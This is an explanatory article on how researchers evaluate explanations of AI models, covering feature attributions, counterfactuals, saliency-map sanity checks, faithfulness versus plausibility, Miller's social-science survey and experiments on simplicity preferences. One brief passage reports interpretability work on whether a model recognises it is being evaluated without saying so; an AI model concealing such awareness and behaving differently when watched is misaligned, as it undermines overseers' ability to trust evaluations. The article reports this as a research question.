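# Disagreement about what makes a good explanation, and what it means for evaluating explanations of AI systems

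## Explanations of AI systems and the problem of judging them

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the workings and outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes until the function fits a set of examples. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of ResNet, a popular image classifier, which has about 50 million parameters and performs some ten billion arithmetic operations to label a single picture. Anyone who has the model can print out all of those operations, but no one could use the printout, even though it would be a complete account of how the model produced the label. An explanation method is a procedure for producing something a person can read.

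Researchers have not agreed on what makes an explanation of an AI system good. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) found "little consensus" on what interpretability is or how to evaluate it. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose or use evaluation metrics and still found no agreement on which metrics are appropriate. Many researchers also use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. Others, including Gilpin and colleagues, distinguish the two, but according to Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, there is no consensus on what the distinction is.

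### One refused loan, explained four ways

In the United States, a lender that turns down a consumer must send a notice giving the "principal reasons", which must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces this duty to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It notes that the federal regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but that the duty still stands. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) points to a European counterpart, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which entitles a person to a clear and meaningful explanation in certain circumstances.

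Shanklin and colleagues describe an invented applicant with four problems on their credit record: a short credit history, high utilization (most of the available credit is already drawn), a delinquency (a missed payment) and several inquiries from other lenders. The model uses the record to calculate a risk score, where higher is worse. Compared with the profile of an approved applicant, the delinquency adds 3 points and the inquiries add 2.5. The short history and high utilization add 4 points, but only when they occur together.

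A *feature attribution* gives each input feature a number for its importance to the output. One common method, the Shapley value, starts from the approved profile, changes the features one at a time to the applicant's values, and records how much the score rises with each change. It then averages each feature's increases over every possible order. The delinquency adds 3 points and the inquiries add 2.5 in any order. History and utilization together add 4 points only once both have changed, so whichever changes second gets all 4 and the other gets 0. Each comes second in half the orders, so each averages 2. The four numbers add up to 9.5, the full difference in score between this applicant and the approved profile.

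A *rationale* is a subset of the features marked as important, without numbers. It is often the top few features from an attribution. For example, a notice with room for two reasons would list the delinquency and the inquiries.

A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. For the applicant with four marks, correcting the utilization alone takes 4 points off the score, more than correcting the delinquency would. If that is enough to get under the lender's cut-off, the counterfactual can be about utilization, which the two-reason notice left out, even though neither explanation contains a miscalculation. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if the utilization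 entry were a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Counterfactual explanations can also mislead people who act on them. Günther and colleagues imagine a bank that turns down a 32-year-old's application and advises her to raise her balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save the money over two years, assuming that being 34 by then will make no difference and that a balance above $14,000 will do at least as well as exactly $14,000. For some models neither assumption holds, and she cannot tell from the explanation whether the bank's model is one of them.

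The lender could also avoid the problem by using an *inherently interpretable* model, one simple enough to serve as its own explanation. Lenders have long used one such model, the scorecard, which awards points for each item on an application. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions call for inherently interpretable models, and that explaining opaque models after the fact (*post-hoc* explanation) is likely to perpetuate bad practice.

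Most of these explanations are *local*, meaning they concern one applicant. A *global* explanation describes how the model behaves in general, for instance which features matter most across all of a lender's decisions. A scorecard can be both, since it shows the whole rule and, with one applicant's points filled in, the single decision. For opaque models, *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) describes a post-hoc way to get a global explanation: a developer trains a small, readable model to imitate the large one, then reads the small one. Local explanations are more common, and feature attribution is the most common type, by Nauta and colleagues' count of papers from 2014 to 2020.

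### Nothing to compare an explanation with

A lender can check a model's predictions against its records of which past borrowers repaid, and count how often the model was right. It can't check explanations of the model the same way, because the records don't include the model's reasons. As Dembinsky and colleagues observe, an evaluator would already need to know the model's internal reasoning to have the true explanation for comparison, and then there would be little left to explain.

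People also mean two different things by the "ground truth" of an explanation. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that drive the outcome in the world from the features that influence the model's output. If a model refuses applicants because of a spurious correlation, a correct explanation under the second meaning has to include the spurious feature. Researchers can build artificial datasets in which they know the right answer, but they rarely know it for real data.

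Full access to a simple model does not remove the difficulty either. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case with a target *y* and two measurements. The second, *x₂*, is unrelated to *y*, and it contaminates the first, so that *x₁ = y − x₂*. The best possible model adds the two, *x₁ + x₂*, and recovers *y* perfectly. It gives both measurements the same weight, although *x₂* has no statistical association with the target or with the model's output. Whether the model "uses" *x₂* depends on the meaning of the word. Removing *x₂* would make the predictions worse, but knowing *x₂* alone does not help anyone guess what the model will predict. In the paper's medical version, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, yet a model still needs the patient's age because normal blood pressure varies with it. Many popular attribution methods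 assign importance to features like *x₂*. Haufe and colleagues criticize the inventors of those methods for never defining what a correct answer would be, and do not conclude that the methods contain a bug.

The same gap exists for the most advanced systems. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looks at the system cards, or published safety reports, for Anthropic's models Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic uses interpretability tools in these reports to investigate questions such as whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated without saying so. There is no independent answer to check the tools against, so it is hard to know how far to rely on them, and most of the examples include this caveat.

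### Why looking is not enough

Without a reference explanation to compare against, many researchers have judged explanations by inspecting them. In Nauta and colleagues' review, one in three of the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look reasonable.

Suppose the attribution for a refused loan puts the most weight on the day of the week the application arrived. The model may have picked up an accidental pattern in its training data, in which case the explanation accurately reports a bad model. Or the model may be fine and the explanation method broken. Gilpin and colleagues made this point in 2018 and added that an explanation can look reasonable while the model follows unreasonable rules, if the explanation has little to do with how the model reached its decision. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate both problems with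 a classifier that labels a picture "bird" and a heat map of the regions that mattered. A sound model with a faithful explanation would produce heat on the bird, but a flawed model with an unfaithful explanation could too. If the heat is elsewhere, either the model or the explanation has failed, and the heat map does not show which. Dembinsky and colleagues consider misplaced trust in a flawed model worse than lost trust in a good one.

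The classic demonstration that judging explanations by eye can mislead also comes from image recognition. A saliency map is a feature attribution for pictures, with each pixel shaded by its importance to the label. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the maps from several popular methods with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture and uses no model or training data. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output. The outline of a bird seems a good reason for the label "bird", so a viewer will tend to accept it whether or not the outline depends on the classifier.

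Adebayo and colleagues then proposed two tests. In one, they replaced the classifier's learned parameters with random numbers, working down from the output layer, and recomputed the map at each stage. A map that reflects what the model has learned should change a great deal. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a new model until it had memorised over 95 percent of them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained model. Two methods passed: plain gradients, which record how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and GradCAM, which works from a late layer of the network. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed, and their maps did not change no matter how much of the model was randomised. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The pattern of positive and negative values in its map almost immediately stopped correlating with the original, but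 a person could still make out the bird after several blocks of the network had been randomised.

Later work has weakened the conclusions about particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the parameter test depends on the data and the task, and that Guided Backprop passed a modified version. Researchers still run the original test on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). The warning about visual inspection does not depend on which methods pass, and it has held up better than the rankings.

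### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour, and *plausibility* is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that many papers conflated the two, and that most did not name the one they were evaluating. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. It will produce sentences that people find reasonable, but nothing guarantees that those sentences match the model's computation. The worst case may be a judge who receives such an explanation with a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

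Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people's ratings cannot measure faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They say that the faithfulness of inherently interpretable models is also a claim that needs checking. For example, attention weights, which show how strongly a language model weights each word of its input, were treated as a built-in explanation until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on them.

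Researchers define faithfulness in somewhat different ways, even before they write down a formula for it. Jacovi and Goldberg define it in terms of the model's "reasoning process", while Shanklin and colleagues define it in terms of the model's behaviour on a particular input. Two models could give identical outputs through different reasoning processes, so an explanation might satisfy one definition and fail the other.

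### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted ways of evaluating explanations into three levels, and later reviews still build on their scheme. *Application-grounded* evaluation tests real users on the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, and the experimenter records whether the explanations improve the diagnoses. Explanations written by other people are the natural baseline. *Human-grounded* evaluation uses lay people and simplified tasks. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or work out what would have to change to get a different output. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and uses a formula as a proxy for quality, such as a count of the features in the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people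 had validated the kind of model or formula being used.

Testing explanations on real users costs far more than scoring them with formulas, which partly explains why only one in five of the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed included any test on users. But the two kinds of test measure different things, so user tests can't simply replace formulas. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they follow the model when it is right and perform better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. An application-grounded test would rate this system highly, but a sound test of faithfulness would reject it.

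Two careful evaluators can therefore read the same refusal notice and disagree about it. They may have different ideas of what an explanation is or which properties it should have. Their purposes may differ, since an applicant wants to know what to fix and a regulator wants to know whether the lender discriminated. Even if they agree that the notice should be faithful, they may measure faithfulness differently. Improving one property can worsen another, and they may not accept the same trade-off. They may also choose different tests, and a notice that helps applicants in an experiment may score badly on a formula.

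## What Miller's survey of the social sciences found

Tim Miller, a computer scientist then at the University of Melbourne, brought older research on how people explain things to each other into explainable AI. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) draws on a review of over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller argues that most researchers in explainable AI rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He thinks they are poor judges of what a lay person will find useful because they understand the models better than anyone else.

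### The count behind the charge

The evidence for the charge comes from a small literature check by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) in *Explainable AI*. They started with a reading list of 23 papers that others had compiled for a 2017 workshop. They excluded one paper, a survey of cognitive science, and judged 17 of the other 22 to be about explainable AI. A paper scored 1 if it cited at least one article about how people explain things that was based on experiments with people, and 2 if it also derived its algorithm from such findings. They separately scored whether each paper used data from human behaviour to evaluate its explanations.

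Eleven of the 17 papers scored 0 for their sources, four scored 1 and one scored 2. The remaining paper cited an article that the three researchers could not find. Four of the 14 papers that had something to evaluate used data from people to evaluate it.

Miller and colleagues call their survey "lightweight" and only illustrative. A score of 0 did not always mean that a paper rested on intuition. For example, a 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues on explaining classifiers scored 0 for its sources, although they had run a series of experiments on how people judge explanations. The much larger count by Nauta and colleagues found similar results on testing.

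### "Why this rather than that?"

Miller considers his most important finding to be that explanations are *contrastive*. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else they had expected. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the event that happened the *fact* and the expected one the *foil*. According to Lipton's Difference Condition, an answer to "Why P rather than Q?" must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q.

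Miller applies this to an imaginary program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders by their features. The program labels one picture a fly and another a beetle, and a user asks why. In Miller's simplified table of features, a fly has five eyes and a beetle has two, which explains the different labels. Both have six legs, two wings, compound eyes and no stinger, so those features can't explain the difference. If the user had asked about a bee instead of a beetle, the number of eyes wouldn't be an explanation, because bees also have five in the table. The correct answer would be that a bee has a stinger and four wings, which has nothing in common with the first answer even though the fly is the same.

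People often leave the foil unsaid. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. A program asked only "why?" therefore has to ask for the foil, infer it or use a default. Miller suggests the normal case as a default. For example, a program that diagnoses glaucoma could show the patient a comparison with typical people who do not have it.

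Some philosophers don't accept that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that people sometimes ask why out of plain curiosity, and that a good answer then traces an unbroken chain of causes. Temple argued that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?". Lipton replied that answering the second question requires a full explanation of P and another of not-Q, far more than the questioner wanted.

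Users of AI systems ask contrastive questions, but they ask other kinds too. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2022) describe interviews with 20 designers about the questions that users ask of 16 machine-learning applications. The interviews produced nine categories of question, one of which is "Why not a different prediction?" Users also want to know about the training data, how well the system performs and what they can do with its output, and a contrast between two outcomes doesn't answer any of these questions.

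Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, turned the Difference Condition into a formal method. The method represents a system as a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and the functions that compute some of them from others. It then compares the causes of the fact with those of the foil and keeps only the differences. To explain why a picture shows a crow, an ordinary attribution would highlight the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. To explain why it shows a crow rather than a magpie, the contrastive method would leave out the features the two birds share and give the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan. Miller demonstrated the method on a classification problem and a planning problem, and conceded that nobody can prove such a definition correct.

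### One or two causes out of many

People rarely give, or expect, all the causes of an event. To study which causes people pick, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a story about a Mr Jones, who dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. In one version Mr Jones has taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view. In another he has taken his usual route but left work early. Participants imagined that they belonged to his family and completed a sentence beginning "If only". They tended to undo the unusual route or the early departure, whichever they had read about. They did not simply choose the least probable event. Participants who imagined belonging to the teenager's family instead more often undid something the teenager had done.

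The story is only a few paragraphs long, but the psychologist Denis Hilton drew a causal diagram of it with over 20 events and 30 causes. Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed the *abnormal conditions model* to explain how people choose among so many causes. In this model, explainers use the background knowledge they share with their listeners to pick out the unusual conditions. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of faulty seals, and also because there was oxygen in the atmosphere. Oxygen is also present at successful launches, so nobody offers it as the explanation. Other experiments in Miller's survey found that people favour deliberate acts over accidents, recent events over earlier ones, and events that someone could have controlled.

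A method that lists the top few features of an attribution already selects by the size of each feature's contribution. A method that followed the research would also need some idea of what its reader takes for granted. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built such a system in *Selective Explanations*. Their model labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and a common attribution method called LIME highlighted the ten words that mattered most to each label. They asked people which words in ten sample reviews were relevant to the verdict, then trained a second, much simpler model to predict these judgements. They used it to grey out any highlighted word that a reader would probably consider irrelevant.

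In their first study, 118 people judged 20 reviews with the model's help. One group saw all the highlights, and two groups saw a selection based on their own earlier input. The researchers had chosen the reviews so that the model was wrong about half of them, which let them measure *over-reliance*, or how often people agreed with the model when it was wrong. Showing only a selection did not significantly change accuracy or over-reliance. People who saw the selected highlights felt they understood the model better but found the work more mentally demanding, probably because they had to provide the input.

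All the participants had judged the same 20 reviews, and their mistakes were concentrated in two of them. In a second study, with 161 people, the researchers therefore gave some groups randomly drawn reviews. They also based the selection on input from the first study's participants. On the random reviews, selection raised accuracy from 74.6 to 81.8 percent and cut over-reliance from 44.4 to 31.5 percent. On the original 20 reviews, it again made no significant difference.

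The gain may have come partly from making the explanations less faithful to the model. For randomly chosen reviews that the model got wrong, selection raised the share of highlights supporting the correct label from 35.9 to 43.5 percent, which made the highlights a better guide to the review but not to the model. In one example, the model called a positive review negative partly because of words such as "this" and "to". Greying out those words helps a reader judge the review, but it also makes the evidence that the model is unsound less noticeable. Lai and colleagues greyed the words out instead of deleting them so that readers could still see what the model had used, and they recommend keeping the full explanation where faithfulness is critical.

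Their system also selects by a different principle from Hilton and Slugoski's. It keeps the words that a reader would expect to matter, whereas the abnormal conditions model favours unusual causes. Lai and colleagues list abnormality as an alternative goal, suited to engineers looking for a model's mistakes, and note that in some uses it is the opposite of relevance. So the finding that people select causes does not establish which causes a machine should select.

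### Causes satisfy people more than probabilities

Suppose someone draws a ball from a bag that contains only red balls and asks why it is red. "Because all the balls in the bag are red" is a poor answer, and "because somebody painted it" is a better one. Miller takes this example from Josephson and Josephson and adds another about a student who asks why they got 50 percent in an exam. The student will not be satisfied to hear that most students scored about 50 percent. An explanation of why most students got that score would be better, and an explanation of what went wrong in the student's own exam would be better still.

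Miller's survey found that people are dissatisfied with a statistic when it is offered as the reason for something, and that the most probable cause is often not the best explanation. The first point implies that a lender should not merely tell an applicant that people with similar records tend to default. The survey illustrates the second with the Challenger explosion, following Hilton. Oxygen is a known cause of the explosion and the faulty seals only a likely one, yet the seals are the better explanation. Miller's heading for the finding, "Probabilities probably don't matter", overstates it, because in the survey it does matter whether an explanation is likely to be true.

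This is harder to apply to machine learning than to exams, because a trained model consists of statistical associations. In an imaginary dialogue in Miller's survey, a user asks a program how it knows that spiders have eight legs. It replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". This statistic is also what caused the program to behave as it does. Similarly, the fact that all the balls in the bag are red explains why a red ball came out, though not why that ball is red. An explanation method can therefore report the causes of a model's output without identifying what causes people to default.

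Miller's contrastive method puts this finding into practice too. An earlier formal model by Kean had applied the Difference Condition using propositional logic, and Miller replaced the logic with a definition of cause by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In Miller's informal version, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three criteria:

1. The facts and the outcome are both true.
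2. If the facts had been different, the outcome would not have occurred.
3. The set contains nothing irrelevant.

If the loan applicant with four problems on their record needed a score 3.5 points lower to be approved, the high utilization and the short credit history would each be a cause of the refusal, because correcting either one takes off 4 points. Correcting only the delinquency (3 points) or only the inquiries (2.5) would not be enough, so neither is a cause alone, but the two together are. The refusal therefore has three separate causes under the definition, and the lender still has to choose which to report.

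### Explanation as conversation

The fourth finding is that explanations are *social*. In Hilton's conversational model, the explainer first works out the cause and then conveys it to someone to close a gap in that person's knowledge. This second stage follows the rules of conversation, which Hilton took from the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice's four maxims concern *quality* (say only what you believe and have evidence for), *quantity* (say as much as the listener needs and no more), *relation* (be relevant) and *manner* (be clear, brief and orderly).

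Experiments suggest that people follow these rules. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a fight at school, and asked them to explain the assault to a partner. Some participants believed that the partner already knew about George's character, others that the partner knew about the circumstances of the fight, and others that the partner knew neither. They cited causes that they thought would be new to the partner.

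Listeners also assume that a speaker is following the rules. Tetlock and Boettger told people that a student studied for either 3 or 31 hours a week, and asked them to predict his grades. When the description also included irrelevant facts about him, the predictions became less extreme in both cases. This *dilution effect* disappeared in a later experiment when the researchers said they had picked the facts at random. People had apparently assumed that everything they were told was relevant. An explanation that lists 20 features, most of them trivial, could therefore weaken a reader's impression of the two that matter.

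A program that explained things in this way would have to track what its user knows and take follow-up questions. Alison Cawsey's EDGE system did both in the early 1990s, explaining complex subjects through dialogue and estimating users' knowledge and expertise from their questions and answers. Cawsey tried it on only a few people and never formally compared it with anything else. When Miller wrote the survey, research on explaining machine-learning models had largely abandoned interactive explanation. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, have since argued for returning to it. They treat explanation as a two-way process in which the recipient can customise and contest what the system offers, and would judge it by how much the recipient comes to understand. Liao and Varshney likewise hold that what makes an explanation good depends on the recipient's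 knowledge and goals, although philosophers disagree about how far this is true.

### Should machines explain the way people do?

The four findings describe how people explain things. They do not show that people explain things well, or that machines should explain things the same way. Anyone who wants to use the findings as a standard for judging explanations also has to say what the explanations are for.

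Miller claims only that human explanation is a good place to start, and he accepts that the findings will not suit every application. His reason for expecting them to carry over to machines is De Graaf and Malle's argument that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents, and so will expect the kind of explanation a person would give. If an explanation is meant to make somebody understand, research on what people can take in is relevant, because an applicant who misses the main reason among 18 trivial ones will not understand the decision well.

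The survey is narrower in scope than the field, however, because it concentrates on "everyday" explanations of why a particular event occurred rather than on the general relationships that scientists explain. A regulator checking a lender for discrimination needs to know about the general relationships. Suppose the lender's model penalises everyone from one district. A contrastive explanation comparing two applicants from that district would satisfy the Difference Condition, but it would be useless to the regulator because it would leave out the penalty, which applies to both applicants.

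Miller's survey also covers biases in how people explain things. People tend to cite inherent features, and will say that spiders are frightening because of their legs even if they learned the fear from their parents. They also tend to prefer simple explanations to more probable ones. Miller thinks that designers can use such preferences. He suggests that if the goal is to create trust, simplicity, generality and fit with existing beliefs could rank "beside or even above likelihood". He also says that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if the aim is to get people to act in some positive way. He acknowledges that the explainer and the recipient would then have different goals, because the recipient wants to understand the decision.

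This is hard to reconcile with the survey's statement that a good explanation must at least be true or likely. It also invites the problem Jacovi and Goldberg described, in which a judge trusts an explanation because it sounds right. A simple, true explanation can justify trust by helping people understand the system. But if a designer chooses an explanation because people will accept it, their acceptance is not evidence that the system deserves trust. Lai and colleagues point to a related tension. Many researchers now want explanations to help people notice when a model is wrong, but people who explain themselves are rarely trying to expose their own mistakes.

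Designers can use the research to predict misunderstandings and correct for the habits behind them, without treating those habits as a standard for good explanations. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022), for example, starts from people's habit of understanding machines by analogy with humans, and examines how their interpretation of an explanation may differ from its intended meaning.

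Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, object on different grounds. They agree that counterfactual explanations, such as telling a refused applicant what income would have been enough, fit Miller's findings well. Such explanations are contrastive and selective, and a lay person can understand them. But to find one, a computer solves a problem that researchers already knew from another field. Given an input *x* that the model *f* labels *y*, it looks for the closest input *x′* that gets a different label:

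minimise *d(x, x′)* subject to *f(x′) = y′ ≠ y*,

where *d* measures the distance between the two inputs. The same formula defines an *adversarial example*, an input altered so slightly that a person may see no difference, although the model confidently gives it the wrong label. Adversarial examples show that a model is brittle, and nobody finds them explanatory.

The 2017 paper that proposed counterfactual explanations anticipated this comparison and gave two replies. The first was that adversarial examples use the wrong measure of distance, one that spreads tiny changes over many variables. Browne and Swift answer that researchers have also made image classifiers err by changing a single pixel, which is a very selective change but explains nothing. The second reply was that altered images are not "possible worlds". Browne and Swift point out that adversarial images still cause errors after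 someone has printed and photographed them. They think the real difference is that a variable like income means something to an applicant, while the brightness of one pixel does not. If they are right, an explanation can have the form people prefer and still fail because its variables mean nothing to them.

### Miller's later proposal

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) himself criticises contrastive explanation, at least as an aid to making decisions. He calls a system "persuasive" when it recommends one option and explains why the others are worse. A doctor who suspects a different disease learns nothing from such a system about the evidence for that disease.

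Miller's alternative, *evaluative AI*, usually makes no recommendation. The user chooses a hypothesis, and the system presents the evidence for and against it. In his sketch of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, the tool narrows seven possible conditions to three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. This explanation concerns the patient's symptoms, whereas an ordinary one concerns the machine's diagnosis.

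Miller says the four findings still apply, since evidence can also be contrastive, selected, causal and interactive. But he now relies more on research into people who decide well. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Those who quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. The standard here is explicit, because the researchers could tell which decisions were better. Miller limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, for which a person is accountable and has time to think. He also admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

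Experiments have so far given mixed results. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely it was that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. One group worked alone. The other groups saw the AI's estimate, the evidence for and against, both, or two buttons that revealed the evidence on request (the evaluative version). Kornowicz scored the estimates by their average squared error, so lower was better, and answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25. The evaluative group had the worst average, 0.23, compared with 0.20 for people working alone and 0.173 for those who saw only the AI's estimate, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group looked at the evidence on both sides every time.

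Kornowicz describes an earlier experiment by Le and colleagues in which people did make better decisions with evidence than with recommendations, and took no longer to decide. Those participants sorted houses into three price ranges using six features, and saw some of the evidence without having to ask for it. Kornowicz's participants had 20 features to consider and were helped by an AI that was not much better at the task than they were. These participants were also lay people recruited online, whereas Miller had in mind experts who would be accountable for their decisions.

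## What experiments show about the explanations people prefer

Philosophers have long held that a good explanation is simple, accounts for many facts and fits with what else people know. Psychologists have tested whether people in general judge explanations this way. They usually describe an event, offer several explanations of it and ask participants to rate them or choose one. The results depend on the question, who is answering it and what they want the explanation for.

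### Coherence and the case of Cheryl

The philosopher Thagard (1989), in *Explanatory coherence*, tried to state these standards precisely enough for a computer to apply them. He proposed seven principles for judging how well a hypothesis *coheres*, or holds together, with other statements. A program called ECHO used the principles to compare rival theories, such as Lavoisier's theory of oxygen and the older phlogiston theory. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, gives a revised version of the principles, which runs roughly as follows:

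1. *Symmetry*: if one statement coheres with another, the second coheres with the first.
2. *Explanation*: a hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, and with any other hypotheses that help it do so. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these links are.
3. *Analogy*: hypotheses cohere if they are analogous and explain analogous things.
4. *Data priority*: reports of observations have some acceptability of their own.
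5. *Contradiction*: contradictory statements do not cohere.
6. *Competition*: two hypotheses that explain the same fact count against each other, unless one helps to explain the other or they explain something together.
7. *Acceptability*: whether to accept a statement depends on how well it coheres with all the others. A hypothesis that explains only a few of the relevant observations is less acceptable if many of the rest remain unexplained.

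ECHO represents each statement as a node in a network, with positive links between statements that cohere and negative links between those that conflict. Activation spreads along the links from the observations until each statement settles at a score between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). The user tells the program what explains what, but does not have to supply probabilities.

The psychologists Read and Marcus-Newhall tested some of these ideas in 1993 with stories such as one about Cheryl, who has gained weight, feels tired and has an upset stomach. Pregnancy would explain all three symptoms. She might instead have stopped exercising, caught mononucleosis and picked up a stomach virus, each of which explains one symptom. Participants rated pregnancy higher than the three causes together, whether they were asked how good the explanation was or how probable it was. They also preferred explanations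 that covered more of the symptoms. Thagard's theory predicts both preferences.

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, pointed out that this result need not show a preference for simplicity, because participants may have picked the explanation they thought was likelier. If each of the four conditions had an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of the other three occurring together would be one in a thousand, compared with one in ten for pregnancy. Read and Marcus-Newhall had asked participants how likely they thought each condition was. For every story, the product of the answers for the three separate causes was lower than the probability participants had given the single cause.

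### One rare disease or two common ones

Lombrozo ran four experiments to separate simplicity from probability. Participants played a doctor on an alien planet, so they could not rely on what they knew about real diseases. Their patient, Treda, had sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes sore minttels but never spots, and a Humel infection always causes spots but never sore minttels. When participants had no information about how common the diseases were, 96 percent chose Tritchet's syndrome alone as the "most satisfying" explanation.

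In the second experiment, 144 students also read how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. Suppose that 50 have Tritchet's syndrome, 268 have Morad's disease and 280 have a Humel infection. If having one disease does not affect the chance of having another, the probability of having both Morad's and Humel is

268/750 × 280/750 ≈ 0.357 × 0.373 ≈ 0.133,

or about 100 aliens in 750. The probability of having Tritchet's is 50/750 ≈ 0.067. Either explanation would guarantee both symptoms, so the symptoms themselves don't favour one over the other, and the two-disease explanation is twice as likely. Yet 67 percent of the students who saw these numbers chose Tritchet's.

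Other groups saw different numbers. Lombrozo then repeated the experiment with 108 people who saw individual aliens test positive or negative instead of reading totals. The table gives the results for the frequencies she reported separately.

| Aliens in 750 with the single disease | Aliens in 750 expected to have both other diseases | Chose the single disease after reading totals | Chose the single disease after seeing individual cases |
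|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 94% | 96% |
| 50 | 56 | 89% | 59% |
| 50 | 73 | 61% | not tested |
| 50 | 100 | 67% | 56% |
| 50 | 504 | 39% | 41% |

Each percentage comes from only 18 or 27 people, but the overall pattern is clear. People took the frequencies into account, but most still chose the single disease when the odds were two to one against it, and about 40 percent did so at ten to one. People who cared only about simplicity would have ignored the frequencies, and people who cared only about probability and calculated it correctly would not have chosen the single disease in any of the last four rows.

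Lombrozo found that the choices in the second experiment resembled those of someone who used the frequencies correctly but started with a bias of about four to one in favour of the single cause. When the frequencies are two to one against the single cause, this bias makes the odds two to one in its favour, or 67 percent, which matches the share of people who chose the single disease. This comparison treats the share of people choosing an explanation as one person's confidence in it, so it describes the group and not necessarily anyone in it. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) describe one possible source of such a bias: people may assume that diseases are rare, in which case having one is generally more likely than having two. This assumption is reasonable on Earth, but not on a planet where each of two diseases affects over a third of the population.

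The preference for a single disease weakened when people did not have to combine the probabilities themselves. In the fourth experiment, one group also read that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases. Only 17 percent of this group chose the single disease, which 50 aliens had, compared with 61 percent of the earlier group that had to work out the combined figure. Another group was not given the combined figure but was asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one. In that group, 46 percent chose the single disease, which was not significantly different from 61 percent. Most participants in the second experiment could do the multiplication as a maths problem, so they may not have realised that it was relevant to choosing an explanation.

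### When people prefer more causes

The Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations* describes a surprising finding by Zemla and colleagues (2017) that people rated more complex explanations higher. They collected 24 explanations of historical, legal, medical and social questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Each of 235 people read one explanation and rated its quality and 20 other attributes. Quality ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with perceived complexity and 0.64 with the number of separate root causes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.82 for how well the parts of an explanation fitted together and 0.47 for how well it fitted with what the reader already knew.

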